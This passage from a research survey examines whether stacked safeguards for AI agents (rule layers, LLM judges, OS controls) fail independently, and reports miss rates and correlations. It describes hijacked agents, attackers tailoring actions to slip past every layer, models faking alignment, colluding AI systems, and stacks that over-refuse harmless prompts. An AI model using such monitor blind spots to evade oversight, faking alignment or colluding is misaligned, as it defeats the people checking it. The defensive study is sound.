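The first change is to supply the operating-system control with the context of the task. Zheng and colleagues found that, across 64 software projects, 73.6% of the rules a computer could check depended on facts outside the rule's own wording. For example, an operating system cannot enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests. A coding agent usually has this information because it has read the project. ActPlane therefore lets agents write rules, but an agent can only add restrictions, not remove any that were in place before it started. A hijacked agent could still fail to restrict itself, but it could not weaken the operator's rules.

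A harness can also pass its decision about a tool call down to the operating system. In *AgentKernel* (2026), one check produces a list of permitted operations based on the agent's intent, the source of its input and whether its memory contains untrusted material. The operating system then enforces that list on the tool's process and any program the tool starts. The decision uses information from the tool-call level, and a script can't bypass it. The harness has to start each tool in a way that lets the operating system apply the right list, so this control requires a change to orchestration, not just an extra filter.

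Kairos would also benefit if the harness attached the tool's name and the source of each argument to outgoing requests, because it would then rely less on matching text. Hempel and colleagues note that tracking labels inside the agent is more precise but requires modifying the agent. A compromised harness could also supply false labels, so Kairos would still need its own check at the exit.

Another option is to keep the control at the tool call and remove the routes around it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) takes away the agent's standing credentials for changing cloud systems. The agent submits a proposed change, a separate service approves that exact change, and a broker carries it out with a short-lived credential. A script on the agent's computer then has no credential to use. This works only if the cloud provider rejects changes from everyone except the broker. A broker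 would not have helped at PocketOS while the stray token was still valid.

Sometimes the information a control needs does not exist anywhere in the finished agent. OpenClaw can serve one person through several channels with a single shared memory, so health details from a private chat could appear in a reply to the person's manager. Palumbo and colleagues split the agent into four, each with its own files and memory, and let them communicate only through one tool. FORGE could then check which agent was asking and what the answer revealed. In their example, the manager learned when the person was free but not that they had a doctor's appointment. The rule that removed reasons for being unavailable still relied on an LLM to recognise them, but the rule on which agents could ask each other questions was ordinary code.

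## Do stacked checks fail independently?

An agent can have controls on its tool calls and at the operating system, along with an input filter and an LLM judge. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) notes that AI developers are adopting this kind of defence in depth. Layering controls adds little protection if they miss the same actions. Chu's map of published defences and the scripted tests of agent frameworks can reveal a missing or broken control, but neither measures how often two working controls fail together.

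Software engineers once proposed having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. AI-written programs have the same problem. In an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, summarised in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

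### The multiplication argument

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran a similar test on checks for agents, using 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. One layer had 174 rules from *AgentTrust* (2026), Yang's earlier system for checking tool calls before they run. Each rule searches the text of the action for a pattern. The other four layers were LLM judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

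A harmful action gets through the stack only if every layer misses it. If the misses of two layers are unrelated, their joint miss rate is the product of their separate rates:

joint miss rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂.

The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action about 1.4% of the time, or on about 8 actions, and they did so on 7. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so by the same calculation Haiku and Opus should both have missed about 6 actions. They both missed 29, almost five times as many.

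A more general formula includes the correlation *r* between the two layers' misses:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

For Haiku and Opus, *r* is about 0.43. For the rules and Opus, it is close to zero.

### Counting equivalent layers

A correlation doesn't directly tell a developer how much protection a second layer adds. Yang therefore converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. Let *g* be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(*p*₁*p*₂). If a stack had *n* independent layers, each with miss rate *g*, its joint miss rate would be *g* to the power *n*. Solving for *n* gives

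equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*).

For the rules and Opus, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125. The result is −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1 layers. A value slightly above 2 means the layers missed the same actions a little less often than chance would predict, but with only 7 joint misses, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.5.

For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052. Dividing the natural log of the joint miss rate by the natural log of *g* gives −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3 layers. The second judge therefore added about a third of what an independent one would have added.

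The measure has a floor, which is its value when the weaker layer adds nothing. Two layers can't jointly miss more actions than the better one misses alone, so

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(*g*).

The floor is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates, but it can be far higher when one layer is much worse than the other. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the actions. Pairing it with a judge that missed 10.5% gives a floor of about 1.9, so the pair would appear to be worth almost two layers even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed. This problem doesn't arise in the two worked examples, where the floors are 1.06 and 1.00.

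The examples count an action as caught if a layer sends it to a person. The table counts it as missed.

| Stack | Actions every layer missed, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
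| Rules and four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Four judges were worth less than a single judge with the rules. Using judges from different companies helped little, if at all. Yang paired a DeepSeek judge with each of the other four on 431 of the actions, and each pair was worth only 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar conclusion for judges that vote on language questions. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula for *k* correlated votes gives

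effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation],

which is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many judges with the same average correlation joined the panel, it could never exceed about 2.6 effective votes. The numbers aren't directly comparable with Yang's, because a majority has to be right in a vote, whereas one layer can block an action by itself. But both studies suggest that judges from different companies share many errors.

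The gap between the two kinds of pair also held when the model changed. In the main test, Sonnet 5 missed 107 actions. When Yang repeated the test with the older Sonnet 4.6, that model missed only 31 but raised many more false alarms. Two judges still counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with one judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18.

### An improvement that added nothing

Developers usually test a guardrail by itself, which Yang shows can mislead them. For a second report, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), Yang wrote extra rules for cloud systems. Tested alone, the rule layer caught 19 more actions with these rules, and its miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.0%. But every stack of three judges already caught all 19, so the extra rules added no coverage.

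They also lowered the number of equivalent layers, because the rules' own miss rate fell while the joint miss rate stayed the same. For the rules and Haiku on one set of actions, the figure fell from 2.03 to 1.81, but the stack was no less safe because the pair still missed two actions together. The number of harmful actions that get past the whole stack is therefore a better guide to whether a change helped than the number of equivalent layers.

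A layer with a worse individual score can also add more to a stack. If sending an action to a person counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the actions and the rules missed 13.9%. The three Claude judges together missed 32 actions. Adding GPT-5.5 would have caught 13 of these, while adding the rules would have caught 28. A developer who chose the fourth layer by its individual score would have picked GPT-5.5 and left 19 actions uncaught instead of 4.

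Even the crude blocklist caught two or three of the actions that each group of three judges missed. But those stacks had no other rules, so the blocklist might add nothing to a stack that already has the full rule layer.

### Does sending an action to a person count?

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 actions to a person. The other judges sent between 2 and 17, and the rules sent 3. The study had no human reviewers, so Yang scored every result twice, once counting the actions sent for review as caught and once counting them as missed. The table lists the five conclusions that Yang considers to reverse depending on which count is used.

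| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between GPT-5.5's misses and each Claude judge's | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 caught that all three Claude judges missed | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

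"Reversed" is too strong for some of these. GPT-5.5 still caught 13 actions that the Claude judges missed, and its miss rate was still the lowest of the four, just below Opus's 10.9%. But the first scoring rule made it look far better than the others, mainly because it passed more decisions to someone else.

The right score depends partly on orchestration. Sending an action to a person stops it, at least for the moment, if the harness waits for an answer, but not if the harness only logs the request and carries on. Even when the harness waits, a tired user may approve a harmful action, so the true miss rate probably lies between the two scores. A developer would need to measure the reviewers' decisions as well as the judge's.

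### How well the result holds on other actions

The rules' low miss rate came mostly from actions the project had used to develop them. The 560 harmful actions came from three collections. The rules missed 6.2% of those in the first collection, on which the project had tuned them. They missed 6.1% in the second, but only after the project had added rules for actions that earlier versions missed. *AgentTrust* reported 96.7% accuracy on this second collection with the updated rules.

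In the third collection, the default rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%). It covered areas those rules do not target, such as cloud access and software deployment. The collection came from the same project, but an independent annotator relabelled it without seeing the original labels. Yang used only cases where the two labels agreed, so the actions should have been relatively clear-cut.

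Even if two layers fail independently, one that misses 52.9% of harmful actions lets through about half of what the other misses. So besides checking for independence, a developer has to check that the rules cover the agent's actual work.

Yang also tested the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from another team. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed 60% to 73%. Pairs of judges were 11% to 19% of the way from the floor to full independence, while the rules paired with one judge were 43% to 49% of the way. Mixing two kinds of check was still better, but by much less than in the main test.

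The main test also did not prove that the rules and judges were independent. Before collecting the final judge verdicts, Yang decided to treat a pair as independent only if a miss by one changed the odds of a miss by the other by no more than a factor of two. No pair met this standard after correction for multiple tests. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with anything from a threefold decrease in the odds to a tenfold increase. It is encouraging that the test found no correlation, but there were so few joint misses that it could easily have failed to detect one.

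### Hard actions or a shared blind spot?

Two judges can miss the same action because it is hard to classify or because they share a blind spot. If the action is hard to classify, the agent may need better information or a human decision. If the judges share a blind spot, replacing one with a different kind of check may be enough.

Joint misses alone don't reveal the cause. In the 1980s, Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately developed programs can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each action has a difficulty *d*, the chance that a judge will miss it, and two judges make independent errors on any given action. Their joint miss rate is then

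average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*.

For example, suppose two judges each miss 70% of the hardest tenth of actions and 4% of the rest. Each misses 10.6% overall, so multiplying their miss rates would give a joint rate of 1.1%. The actual joint rate would be 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.04², or about 5.0%. This is close to the 5.2% for Haiku and Opus, even though the hypothetical judges share no weakness except finding the same actions hard.

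Yang tried to measure how much of the excess came from difficulty. For each pair of judges, Yang estimated an action's difficulty from how many of the other layers missed it. When those layers were the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% or 62% of the excess, depending on how reviews were scored. Including the rules lowered the share to 32% or 48%, because an action that gets past text patterns isn't necessarily hard for a judge.

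More seriously, this method can count a shared blind spot as difficulty. If every LLM judge has trouble with the same kind of action, the other judges will also miss it, and the action will count as hard. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each question. On the main dataset, difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent voters. The tasks were different, but the results may also differ partly because some questions are easy for people and hard for models.

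Yang also tested one possible shared blind spot, a feature of the text that might fool several judges at once. Actions with this feature got past both judges in a pair less often than other actions did. But no pair of judges both missed more than three actions with the narrower version of the feature, so the result is weak evidence against this explanation and has little bearing on others. Yang concludes that the data cannot establish whether judges miss the same actions because those actions are difficult or because of a shared mechanism.

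### When an attacker adapts

Nobody in Yang's study changed an action after learning that a check had blocked it. The result of about two layers therefore applies to fixed collections of actions, not to an attacker searching for one that every layer misses. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the stack's judges to block it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested safeguards against adaptive attackers, but in chatbots rather than agents. They put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023 and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included text filters, classifiers of the model's internal activity, and a guard model that judged both requests and answers. For each safeguard, an automated attacker searched for wording that would get past it.

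On the main model, attacks succeeded 74% of the time without a safeguard. Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference, one reduced the rate to 65%, and the guard model reduced it to 3%. A different type of attacker succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time with only a thirtieth as many attempts, so a layer that works well against one attacker may be much weaker against another.

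Yang cites an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 between pairs of safeguards. The revised version has a control that makes such figures much harder to interpret. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model in separate runs and found a correlation of 0.62 between the requests that succeeded in each. With the guard model excluded, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which was no higher, within the precision of the test, than for the unprotected model. Accounting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation. As in Yang's study, the safeguards clearly failed on many of the same cases, but the data could not show that their designs were the reason.

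The combined safeguards were weaker than the separate tests suggested. Without the guard model, 47% of attempts succeeded against all six remaining safeguards when the attacker faced them one at a time, but 57% succeeded when the attacker faced them together. The six together still stopped more attempts than the strongest of them alone, against which 65% succeeded. With the guard model included, 2% of attacks on the full stack succeeded, no measurable improvement on the 3% that succeeded against the guard model alone.

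Stacking also made the chatbot refuse more harmless requests. With a single safeguard, it refused between 8% and 39% of 100 harmless prompts. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60% of the prompts were refused under at least one of them. With the safeguards stacked, the chatbot refused 83%, including 23 prompts it had not refused under any single safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions among the safeguards, two of which change what the model reads or how it produces an answer.

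Yang's method would not find such interactions, because each layer judged the original action and the study combined the verdicts afterwards. The study also tested only single actions. A live agent may try a different call after a block, and each new attempt is another chance to find an action that every layer misses. A developer can use recorded verdicts to choose which layers to combine, but still needs to test the assembled agent, preferably against an attacker that can adapt to it.

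### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

The same problem can arise in training. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether different AI safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. In their example, ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but still 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

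They compared seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** Another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** Developers find and change patterns in the model's internal activity.
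- **Scientist AI:** Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** A person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and training turns their combined work into a stronger system.

The table shows which conditions could make each technique fail, according to Dung and Mai.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
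|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
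| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share almost all their weaknesses, so using all three may add much less safety than it appears to. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

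Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reason from how the techniques work and don't measure failure rates. Two techniques can share a weakness and still fail on different occasions, so the table can't provide the failure correlations that the multiplication argument needs. Some entries are also debatable. For instance, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai warn in the text that it may be prone to both.

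Their argument is still relevant to agents that use one language model to check another. If both models learned safe behaviour through similar training, the same unusual situation could make both fail. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, advises developers to count a model as one layer of defence, however much safety training or prompting it has had, and to avoid using the same model to guard itself. Several of the systems that Li and colleagues' search produced use the agent's own model as the judge. A judge from another company avoids this, but the DeepSeek results suggest that it doesn't give the agent a second independent layer. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, lists whether an agent's protections fail independently enough as a key unanswered question, and recommends deterministic checks for whatever they can decide.
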